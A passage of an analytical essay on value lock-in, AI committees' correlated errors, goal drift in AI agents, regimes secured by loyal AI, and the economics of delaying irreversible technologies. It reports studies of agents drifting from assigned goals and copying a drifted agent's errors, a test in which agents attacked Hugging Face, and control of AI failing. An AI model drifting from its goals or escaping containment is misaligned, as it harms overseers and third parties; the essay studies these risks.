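A majority vote of five copies is wrong about 0.001 percent of the time. Each additional pair of copies cuts this error rate by a factor of almost 30, so an institution that makes several hundred times as many decisions needs only about four more copies to keep its total number of errors the same.

It is reasonable to assume that small hardware faults are independent, because a damaged chip on one continent doesn't affect a chip on another, but errors of judgement are a different matter. Identical copies that receive the same question will usually make the same mistake. Suppose one question in a thousand misleads every copy. The majority is then wrong at least 0.1 percent of the time however many copies vote, which is about a hundred times as often as five independent copies. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a committee grows,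 its error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause makes its members more likely to be wrong than right.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weaker models pulled the vote down, but they can't fully explain the result, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75 percent of the time would have a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated when models are accurate and when they come from the same developer. Both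 conditions would hold in an institution that relied on copies of one excellent model.

An institution that decides by a vote among five copies of an AI could also change its voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to show that correlated errors can change how many votes a committee should require, and that the best number depends on whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a proposal is worse. An institution that feared one catastrophic action more than many missed opportunities might let any copy veto a proposal. If each copy wrongly rejected 1 percent of good proposals, independently of the others, together they would block about 5 percent. The veto rule would still let a catastrophic action through if the same argument misled all five copies.

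### Applying an old goal to a new world

An institution can store its goal perfectly and still later apply it differently. Error correction protects the stored data, but an AI that acts in the world also has to learn, and what it learns may change its values. Suppose the founders told an AGI to preserve democracy, and people later learned to make digital copies of their minds. Someone who made a thousand copies of herself might claim a thousand votes. The founders never said whether she should have them, and either answer could be faithful to what they meant.

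Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original AI and describing the situation to each in a different way. If their answers depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, something irrelevant is influencing the decision. Varying the briefings makes the copies' errors more independent, though the copies still share everything they learned in training. The method also gives a lot of power to whoever prepares the briefings. A copy restarted after a thousand years would need to learn a great deal of history before it could judge anything, and whoever briefed it would choose which history to include.

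Current AI agents provide some early evidence about drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues tested agents on long tasks and found that all of them tended to drift from their assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure. Newer agents did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where they were told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits and mostly stuck to this goal under pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. An AI that supervises another may therefore pick up its errors. This supports two of Finnveden and colleagues' proposals, resetting systems often and using supervisors that see less of the material. However, these experiments cover single tasks, so they are weak evidence about what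 careful designers could achieve over decades.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of advanced AI is impossible. According to the reconstruction of his argument in *Why They Disagree* (2025), he compares such control to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more. That standard seems too strict for an institution that can recover from mistakes, since a bug in one copy does little harm if the others catch it. His argument is stronger when all the copies share a bug or when systems rewrite themselves. Even if he is right, people wouldn't necessarily regain control. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure to solve alignment would more likely leave AI systems in charge with goals that nobody chose.

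An institution determined to keep its values from drifting could forbid philosophical research that might unsettle them, or stop technological progress altogether. This would make lock-in easier to achieve but probably much worse to live under. Stopping technological progress too early might also shorten the institution's life, because its society could not leave Earth before the ageing Sun made it uninhabitable. Institutions that allowed philosophical research to continue might all end up with similar values, in which case their founders' choices would matter less.

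### MacAskill's mechanisms and estimate

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, imagining a dominant power that instructs an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of military and police robots. The power could restart the original AGI from time to time to check that its successors were still loyal. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty. A country might also bind itself alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against the use of weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating hurt the country itself.

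Very long lives could have a similar effect, because a ruler who never died would never need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and putting a copy in every important post. The historical evidence is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Immortality would therefore do little to extend most dictators' rule unless they could also prevent coups and lost wars.

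People might also design their successors. If most future minds are AI systems, their makers can choose those systems' values, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him sincerely would not need to spy on them, though their approval would not be evidence that he ruled well. Democracies could also lock in their values by mistake. If moral views improve partly because young people don't inherit all of their parents' opinions, parents who pass on their values perfectly could end that progress. Adults might also alter their own minds, for example to make it impossible to doubt their religion.

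Other changes would make disruption less likely. A society that had invented nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even without such a power, borders could become permanent if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Castles gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks a defensive advantage could last if there were no new weapons left to invent. He thinks this is especially true between stars, where the first settlers might keep whatever they claimed.

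He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500. If a well-informed observer in 2100 could put the chance of the good outcome at either 79 or 21 percent, the variance would be about 1,660, a third lower. The expected variance would also fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that events settle the outcome by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that they leave the odds unchanged.

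MacAskill presents this figure as his own view and doesn't derive it. It depends heavily on when AGI arrives, and he cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave AGI a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045. MacAskill's estimate implies that about two-thirds of the variance will probably remain at the end of the century, a less dramatic result than the mechanisms might suggest.

### Lock-in escape velocity

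A regime could secure its power indefinitely in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues describe the same process and add that even rulers with no long-term ambitions might begin it. If AGI caused many decades' worth of upheaval in a few years, rulers would have to make their position unusually stable just to keep it for the rest of their lives.

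Whether the process works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of failing in the first stage. If the risk stays the same, the regime's chance of surviving ten stages is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. If the risk halves with each stage, the regime's chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which approaches about 81 percent.

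These stages also get longer. If the first lasts 10 years and each lasts twice as long as the one before, ten stages last 10,230 years in total and 17 last about 1.3 million years. The next table compares four invented patterns of risk.

| Risk of failure | Lasts 10,230 years | Lasts 1.3 million years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% in every stage | 35% | 17% | 0% |
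| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 70% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk per stage is constant, the regime will eventually end, but it still has a one-in-six chance of lasting more than a million years. For people living under it, that is hardly better than a regime that lasts forever. Keeping the risk constant is difficult because each stage is twice as long as the last, so the risk per year has to halve each time.

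Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, shows that something can survive forever only if its yearly risk keeps falling towards zero. Making more copies can achieve this. If someone starts with one hard drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail, the data has a 29 percent chance of surviving forever, even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. But the drives must fail independently, because any constant risk of losing them all at once, however small, eventually destroys the data. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation this century. At that rate, a regime with no other weaknesses would have a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,230 years, but only a 27 percent chance of lasting 1.3 million years. They think an AI civilisation would face a lower risk,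 because it could survive without sunlight after an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption.

Past states don't appear to have reached a point where they could last indefinitely. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. An individual state's risk may have kept rising even after the average levelled off, because the most fragile states would have ended early and left sturdier ones in the sample. But none of these states could automate its army or copy its officials, so their history is better evidence of how hard it has been to make a state last than of whether AGI could do it.

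AI agents also look more like the case of constant risk, at least for now. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that their success rate falls on longer tasks roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute. An agent that completes tasks of a certain length 80 percent of the time would then complete tasks three times as long about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most of these failures are mistakes rather than changes of goal. An institution would need supervisors and frequent resets to stop them from accumulating.

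If escape velocity is possible, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may already have passed it. Their liberal values have survived in a recognisable form for some 250 years, and would last much longer if the United States won a race to build superintelligent AI and based new institutions on them. An early choice could therefore matter for a very long time. But the example is little evidence that anyone could have planned this, because the values lasted through a civil war and many constitutional amendments, and we can't tell how much of their success was due to the founders' design.

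### Constant change, rivals and resistance

One objection is that no political order has lasted anything like a million years. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still comes to rest. This analogy shows only that a long period of change can end. Finnveden and colleagues give a better reply by examining what brought down past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and a world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to. Loyal AI would likewise protect a regime from a mutiny by its own army. But a list of known causes may be incomplete, and a regime that lasted for millions of years would have time to encounter causes nobody had thought of.

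The economist Robin Hanson is not convinced that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities, companies and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, he notes, but it "consistently rots". The software comparison is only partly fair, because old software usually stops working when the machines and programs around it change, even though its own code stays the same. An institution could avoid this by keeping its surroundings fixed too, but it would then stagnate.

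Hanson's more important objection is that stable values achieve little unless those who hold them also take over the world. He thinks this would require a sudden takeoff, in which one AI quickly became more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts that will happen. Finnveden and colleagues avoid part of this objection because their institution could also arise by agreement among the major powers. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull ahead, because even a small lead could become decisive if AI improved fast enough. If capability doubled every year, America's average lead of about seven months would make its models 1.5 times as capable as China's. If capability doubled every month, they would be 128 times as capable. They therefore disagree largely about how fast AI will improve and how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

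Hanson also expects competition with aliens in roughly a billion years, which would keep lock-in from lasting forever but leave plenty of time for it to matter. He worries more about remedies, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could itself freeze them. He thinks values would freeze much sooner this way than if they were left to compete.

Jedlička raises a different objection, to scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. He argues that these scenarios include the feedback that deepens the loss but leave out the resistance it would provoke. People who lose their jobs or independence might organise against those who profit from AI, and the conflict could slow AI's spread or change its direction. This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into permanent powerlessness. The objection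 is weaker against deliberate lock-in, and Jedlička allows that suppressing such a conflict could fix a society's path permanently.

Resistance is most likely to succeed while rulers still need other people's cooperation. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, were organised and determined, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the machines stayed. Those soldiers could have refused to go, a risk that a government with a loyal AI army would not face.

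## When to decide about a technology that may be irreversible

A ban on automated armies would be easiest to pass while rulers still depend on human soldiers, but nobody can yet be sure that it is necessary. David Collingridge described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

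### Choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct

Collingridge's solution was to favour technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than to rely on better forecasts. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He applied this list to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

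The advice avoids part of the dilemma, because people can see these features before they know what will go wrong. Suppose one large power station costs 500, while fifty small ones supply the same electricity for 11 each, or 550 in total. If the government builds five small stations and then discovers a fault that makes the design useless, it has lost 55 instead of 500. On these invented numbers, the small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of such a fault is above about 10 percent. The government needs a rough idea of how often large projects go wrong, but it doesn't have to predict the fault.

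Collingridge also warned that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, a process he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners who expect demand to grow build extra capacity, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and the planners conclude that they were right.

Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of his remedies. They also criticise Collingridge for not saying who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it. This gap is serious because he wanted different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Vetoes can prevent a bad commitment, but a company that profits from an established technology could also veto attempts to correct it.

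His list of features doesn't fit AI very well. A closed model that runs in a few enormous data centres has most of them, yet its developer can withdraw it in a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An open-weight model fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. For software, who controls the copies is a better guide than the size of the investment to how easily people can correct a mistake.

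### What it is worth to wait

Correctable technologies aren't always available, so a government may have to choose between deploying one it can't withdraw and waiting until it knows more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits can give the wrong answer in such cases. An example with invented numbers shows why.

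A government can deploy a new technology now or wait for one period. Deploying now yields 10 in the first period. In the second, the technology yields 20 with probability 0.8 or causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.2. The government can't withdraw it, so deploying now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 6.

If the government waits, it gives up the first 10. But suppose that by the second period researchers have found out whether the technology is harmful. The government then deploys it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth

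0.8 × 20 = 16.

A government that forgot about the research would deploy now instead of waiting. It would expect to know no more in the second period, when deploying would be worth 16 − 20 = −4, so it would expect to do nothing then. It would therefore value waiting at 0, which is less than the 6 it would get from deploying now. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 0 to 16, and this difference is the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, because the calculation uses only averages. For the same reason, Dixit's investor holds off building a plant in case the price falls.

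A government that waits still gets the 20 if the technology is safe, so the 20 doesn't affect the choice. By waiting, it gives up the first period's gain of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. When waiting would reveal for certain whether the technology is safe, deploying now is better only if the immediate gain exceeds the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause.

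Small changes to the example can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 16 |
| Withdrawing the technology costs 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Nobody learns anything without deployment | 6 | 0 |
| A disaster costs 40 instead of 100 | 18 | 16 |
| The chance of disaster is 5% instead of 20% | 24 | 19 |

If the government can withdraw a harmful technology before the loss occurs, it pays the cost of withdrawal, c, instead of losing 100. Deploying now is then worth 26 − 0.2c, which is better than waiting whenever c is below 50, or five times the first period's gain.

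Research may also only partly reveal whether a technology is harmful. Suppose tests never flag a safe technology as harmful but miss some harmful ones. Waiting is then better than deploying now only if the tests would catch more than half of the harmful technologies, because otherwise the government too often waits and then deploys a harmful technology anyway.

A small trial offers a compromise. Suppose the government deploys the technology at one tenth of full scale, which is enough to reveal whether it is harmful, but can't undo what it has deployed. It gains 1 now. It then gains 20 from full deployment if the technology is safe, or loses 10 if it isn't. The trial is worth

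1 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 15.

That is slightly worse than waiting if researchers would have discovered the truth anyway. If the truth can be discovered only through use, the trial is much better than deploying fully (6) or doing nothing (0).

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that are considering AI. By running a pilot, a company can learn things about its own organisation that it wouldn't learn by waiting, and it can still decide against full deployment. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision is an option only if the company has a real right to continue or stop, its loss is limited if things go badly, and it still has a meaningful decision to make. A trial that nobody would be willing to end is therefore just the first stage of deployment.

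### Why two models of AI adoption disagree

Economists have built larger models of the same choice for AI, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a technology like AI gradually. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one and could replace it in every sector of the economy. But it may also lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old technology.

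Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving in each year, so every quiet year is a little reassuring. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent.

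A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it gains in a year exceeds the expected cost of being stuck with the technology after a disaster, so the least dangerous sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that only about 3 percent of sectors should have adopted the technology after 20 years.

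If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth favors waiting because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of the total benefits. This holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

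These durations are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on how fast society learns. If a disaster would take an average of two years to arrive instead of 20, the same formula allows full adoption after about 12 years instead of 43.

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that society learns about a technology at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people have adopted AI, from zero if nobody uses it to certainty if everyone does.

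Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but causes damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Without any learning, a government should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, adopting it gives an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But if the government can withdraw a harmful technology for free, it keeps the benefit in the second period only when AI is safe, which is worth 0.7. Adopting AI is therefore worth 0.5 overall, even though it looks like a bad idea at first. Ignoring discounting, adoption is worthwhile up to a 40 percent chance of harm. (Gans's draft implies a limit of 67 percent because of a sign error, but his result points in the right direction.)

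The next table shows how learning before the second period changes the best rate of adoption in Gans's model, compared with no learning.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only through use | Faster | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, otherwise faster or unchanged |
| Researchers learn without use | No change | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, otherwise no change |

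The two models' conclusions are closer than they first appear. If adoption can't be reversed and AI looks beneficial on balance, Gans also recommends more caution. His strongest case for speed assumes that people can learn only through use and can always withdraw what they have adopted, and Acemoglu and Lensman make neither assumption. They say that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

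### Which harms show up in a small trial

Neither view of learning fits every harm from AI. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in a thousand. A trial with 3,000 users has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case, although researchers would still have to notice it. If the full product has 300 million users, the trial is one hundred-thousandth of that size.

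Other harms depend on many people using the technology at once. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly after deployment. In schools, AI might make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but later offer them new ways to learn. Either effect would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and a small trial might make the technology look safer or more harmful than it is.

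Trials lose much of their value in such cases. Gans assumes that a trial at one tenth of full scale has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a harmful technology. Under that assumption, a trial that finds nothing lowers the probability of harm in the earlier example from 20 to about 18 percent, which is still too high to justify full deployment. The trial is then worth only 0.6 instead of 15. The best first step is to deploy at three quarters of full scale, but even that is worth only 7.25. If a harm appears only at large scale and nobody can undo the deployment, there may be no way to discover it without risking large losses.

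Tests of AI can also cause harm if the laboratory can't contain the system it is testing. OpenAI learned something important from the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face bore some of the harm.

The right time to decide also depends on who is deciding. A small country can wait and learn from what AI does elsewhere without adopting it. But if every country waits for the others, nobody discovers the harms that only use reveals. A government that runs a careful trial therefore produces information that is worth more to the world than to its own citizens, which is a good reason for other countries to share the cost.

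### Setting a speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. People may learn about the dangers as the technology grows and as time passes. Some harms may become apparent only after both, such as a side effect that appears years after many people have been exposed. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care more about large gains and less about large losses than the public does.

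They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives, setting it at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. A company that has seen private evidence of danger can still go more slowly, and its caution also benefits the public. Under further conditions, this is the only policy with the same guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

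The proof depends on generous assumptions about companies. In the model, a company never profits from a technology that turns out to harm society, although real companies have often profited from pollution. The model also has only one company, which has no reason to hurry to stay ahead of rivals. The model shows what form a limit should take, but the regulator still has to estimate the harm to decide how strict the limit should be.

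Judgements about whether a pause came too early can become outdated quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo support speed limits in principle, but in hindsight they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the largest AI models premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't prove the letter was right, since a six-month pause in 2023 might not have affected it.

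### Waiting to make a technology safer

Waiting can reveal whether a technology is dangerous, but it also gives people time to make it less dangerous. Suppose that in the original example nobody learns anything during the first period, but engineers reduce the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, compared with 6 for deploying now. Waiting is better only if engineers can get the chance of disaster below about 12 percent.

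The timing then depends on how much a month of research improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator that promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a fixed monthly limit and that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late. The limit on delay is meant to stop a rival from taking the lead. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months.

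The most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a developer spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take about three months, and all of them at least 17 months. The two promises allow 30 months, 18 for development and 12 for delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can satisfy both promises. In practice, the research must be more productive than that, because the developer must also use some of its computing power to improve its models.

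One policy that can work is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development schedule with a delay. The delay sacrifices less than it might seem to, because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario. A developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version that loses customers the least value pauses development for 7.5 months, and they lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If research is only just productive enough for the developer to keep both promises under a more cautious version, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the five-year value.

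These percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The more useful result is that a government can't promise both a strict limit on risk and a short delay without some evidence of this effect.

In the model, a slowdown can also increase danger. Some risk comes from training a more powerful AI system, and some comes from each month that people use the existing ones. A pause in training stops only the first kind. If developers spread the same advances over more months without making their systems safer, the total risk goes up.

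### When delay is irreversible too

The original example assumes that a government that waits loses only the first period's gain. The loss can be much larger if customers and skilled workers move elsewhere in the meantime, because some of the later benefits may then be gone for good. In the example, deploying now becomes the better choice if waiting would forfeit more than five-eighths of the later gains.

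The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point against the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should prevent serious harms even before they have proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong version of the principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Approving a new medicine too early may kill patients, but so may approving it too late, and the deaths are irreversible either way. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defends a narrower principle, under which regulators who know little about a harm that would be irreversible should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it later.

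How much they should give up for that ability depends on what it is worth. In the original example, waiting is worth 16 and deploying now is worth 6, so the government should give up at most 10 for the chance to wait and learn. If the worst loss were 40 instead of 100, it should give up nothing, although the technology would be just as irreversible. Irreversibility means only that a mistake would last. The government also needs to know how likely and how bad the mistake would be, and what it would have to give up to avoid it.

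*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most extreme version of the case against delay. Bostrom considers only people alive now, all of whom will otherwise die. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. To use invented numbers, if someone has 40 years left to live and could expect 400 if superintelligence goes well, accepting any risk of immediate death below 90 percent would raise their life expectancy.

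This calculation compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence at all, but a government considering a delay is choosing between superintelligence now and superintelligence later. Roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay means that about that share of people alive today would miss the benefits. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, reducing it to 19.4 percent is enough to make up for that loss. This estimate ignores that older people have more to lose from waiting, but it suggests that even someone who cares only about people alive now should favour a delay if safety research is making reasonable progress. Bostrom also includes safety progress in his models, and in one of them a pause can be worth more if it comes later, according to Gan.

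In his introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective too, with the aim of minimising existential risk. That would probably change the answer greatly, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a delay of a few years would do them very little harm. Readers can also disagree with him without caring about future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, partly because he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

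Delay may also let a rival take the lead. Suppose a rival might deploy the technology while the government in the original example waits, and a disaster would harm both countries equally. Waiting then protects the government's citizens only if the rival waits too. If the rival is more than 50 percent likely to deploy, and a second deployment wouldn't change the chance of disaster, the government does better by deploying. An agreement that makes the rival likely to wait can therefore make waiting worthwhile for both.

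In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that countries gain much by giving up regulation to stay ahead in AI. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that a temporary lead isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty for investors.

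If rivals can close a gap in months, as the evidence about short leads suggests, a country that pauses may soon lose its lead, but it may also regain it soon afterwards. Losing the lead would then be harmful but not irreversible. The loss becomes irreversible only if AI improves fast enough to make a small lead decisive, as MacAskill expects. People who expect this have more reason to fear losing a race, but also more reason to fear what the winner might do with AI that nobody has had time to test.

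### What a decision-maker needs to know

A government can't calculate the best moment to act from general principles, but it can use the models to decide what to measure. The size of the worst loss is usually the hardest to measure. If the loss in the original example were 10,000 instead of 100, a 0.1 percent chance of disaster would cancel the first period's gain, and no test can establish a probability that small for an event that has never happened. Averages also become less useful when the worst outcome is extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under existential risk from AI, finds that its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. It still concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe, even under more conservative assumptions.

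It is easier to estimate how quickly governments can learn about a technology without fully deploying it. They could list the harms that past AI products have caused and count how many appeared in tests or small trials before release. In the original example, waiting is worthwhile if tests catch more than half of harmful technologies. A review might find that tests catch most dangerous skills, such as the ability to write malicious software, but few effects on schools or jobs. The government would then have reason to require tests before the release of models with dangerous skills, and to introduce AI into schools in stages, comparing schools that use it with schools that don't.

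The difficulty of withdrawing a technology has to be measured repeatedly, because it grows as people come to depend on the technology. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day and record how much longer the work took and how many mistakes staff made. Repeating this every year would show how fast its dependence was growing. The hospital would also have to count costs that a one-day test would miss, such as hiring and training replacements for staff who had left.

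Because the cost of withdrawal grows, the government has limited time to learn whether the technology is harmful. Suppose withdrawal costs 10 at first and doubles every year, and the other numbers in the original example stay the same. Deploying now is better than waiting only if withdrawal would cost less than 50 when the government discovers any harm, so use must reveal the harm within a little over two years. If keeping trained staff and older equipment slowed the growth to 50 percent a year, the government would have almost four years.

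## How early AI rules harden or erode

A government that decides in time must still write its decision into rules and set up offices to enforce them. The rules and offices can become as hard to change as the technology, so an early mistake may last. They can also disappear before they do any good. Some early AI rules have already become hard to change, and others have already disappeared.

### Why institutions are hard to change

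*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) extends Arthur's account of competing technologies to institutions. Suppose a country requires AI companies to report accidents. The government hires staff and builds a reporting system, and would have to pay set-up costs again if it changed its approach. With practice, officials and companies follow the procedure more efficiently. Other countries copy the forms, because companies would rather fill in one kind than several. People also make plans that depend on the rule lasting. Some train as auditors, for example, and then have a reason to defend the rule whether or not it prevents accidents.

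Pierson uses an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball to show how much early events matter. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the expected share to only 50.5 percent. Unlike Arthur's market, the urn can settle at any mixture, although Pierson suspects that many real processes have only two possible outcomes.

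He also argues that political mistakes are harder to correct than commercial ones. Investors can profit by funding a neglected technology, but they can't profit in the same way from backing a better law. A badly run agency rarely loses its customers to a rival. Voters struggle to tell which policy caused a problem, and a politician who changes course suffers politically before the next election, while a successor gets the credit. Lawmakers may also deliberately make a law hard to repeal because their opponents could soon be in power.

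Some of Pierson's evidence shows less persistence than his argument suggests. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than about 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. That is impressive, but the other 30 had fallen below it, and the research covered only organisations that had once been very successful. Pierson also gives the counterexample of the British government moving the country to the metric system, which a market could hardly have done, though road signs still use miles. The switch was fairly cheap, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to make it together. A government can probably undo this kind of lock-in more easily than the kind that comes from high switching costs.

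Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that governments in a crisis often use existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than inventing new ones. The purpose, membership and staff of the first AI bodies will therefore make some later policies easier and others harder. Stix adds that building a new institution can be quicker than changing an old one, which suggests that a government with an unsuitable body will often add another beside it. The EU now has an AI Office, an AI Board, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum. Their leaders spent part of two meetings in November 2026 discussing how the bodies could work together (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

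### The EU AI Act after 64 months

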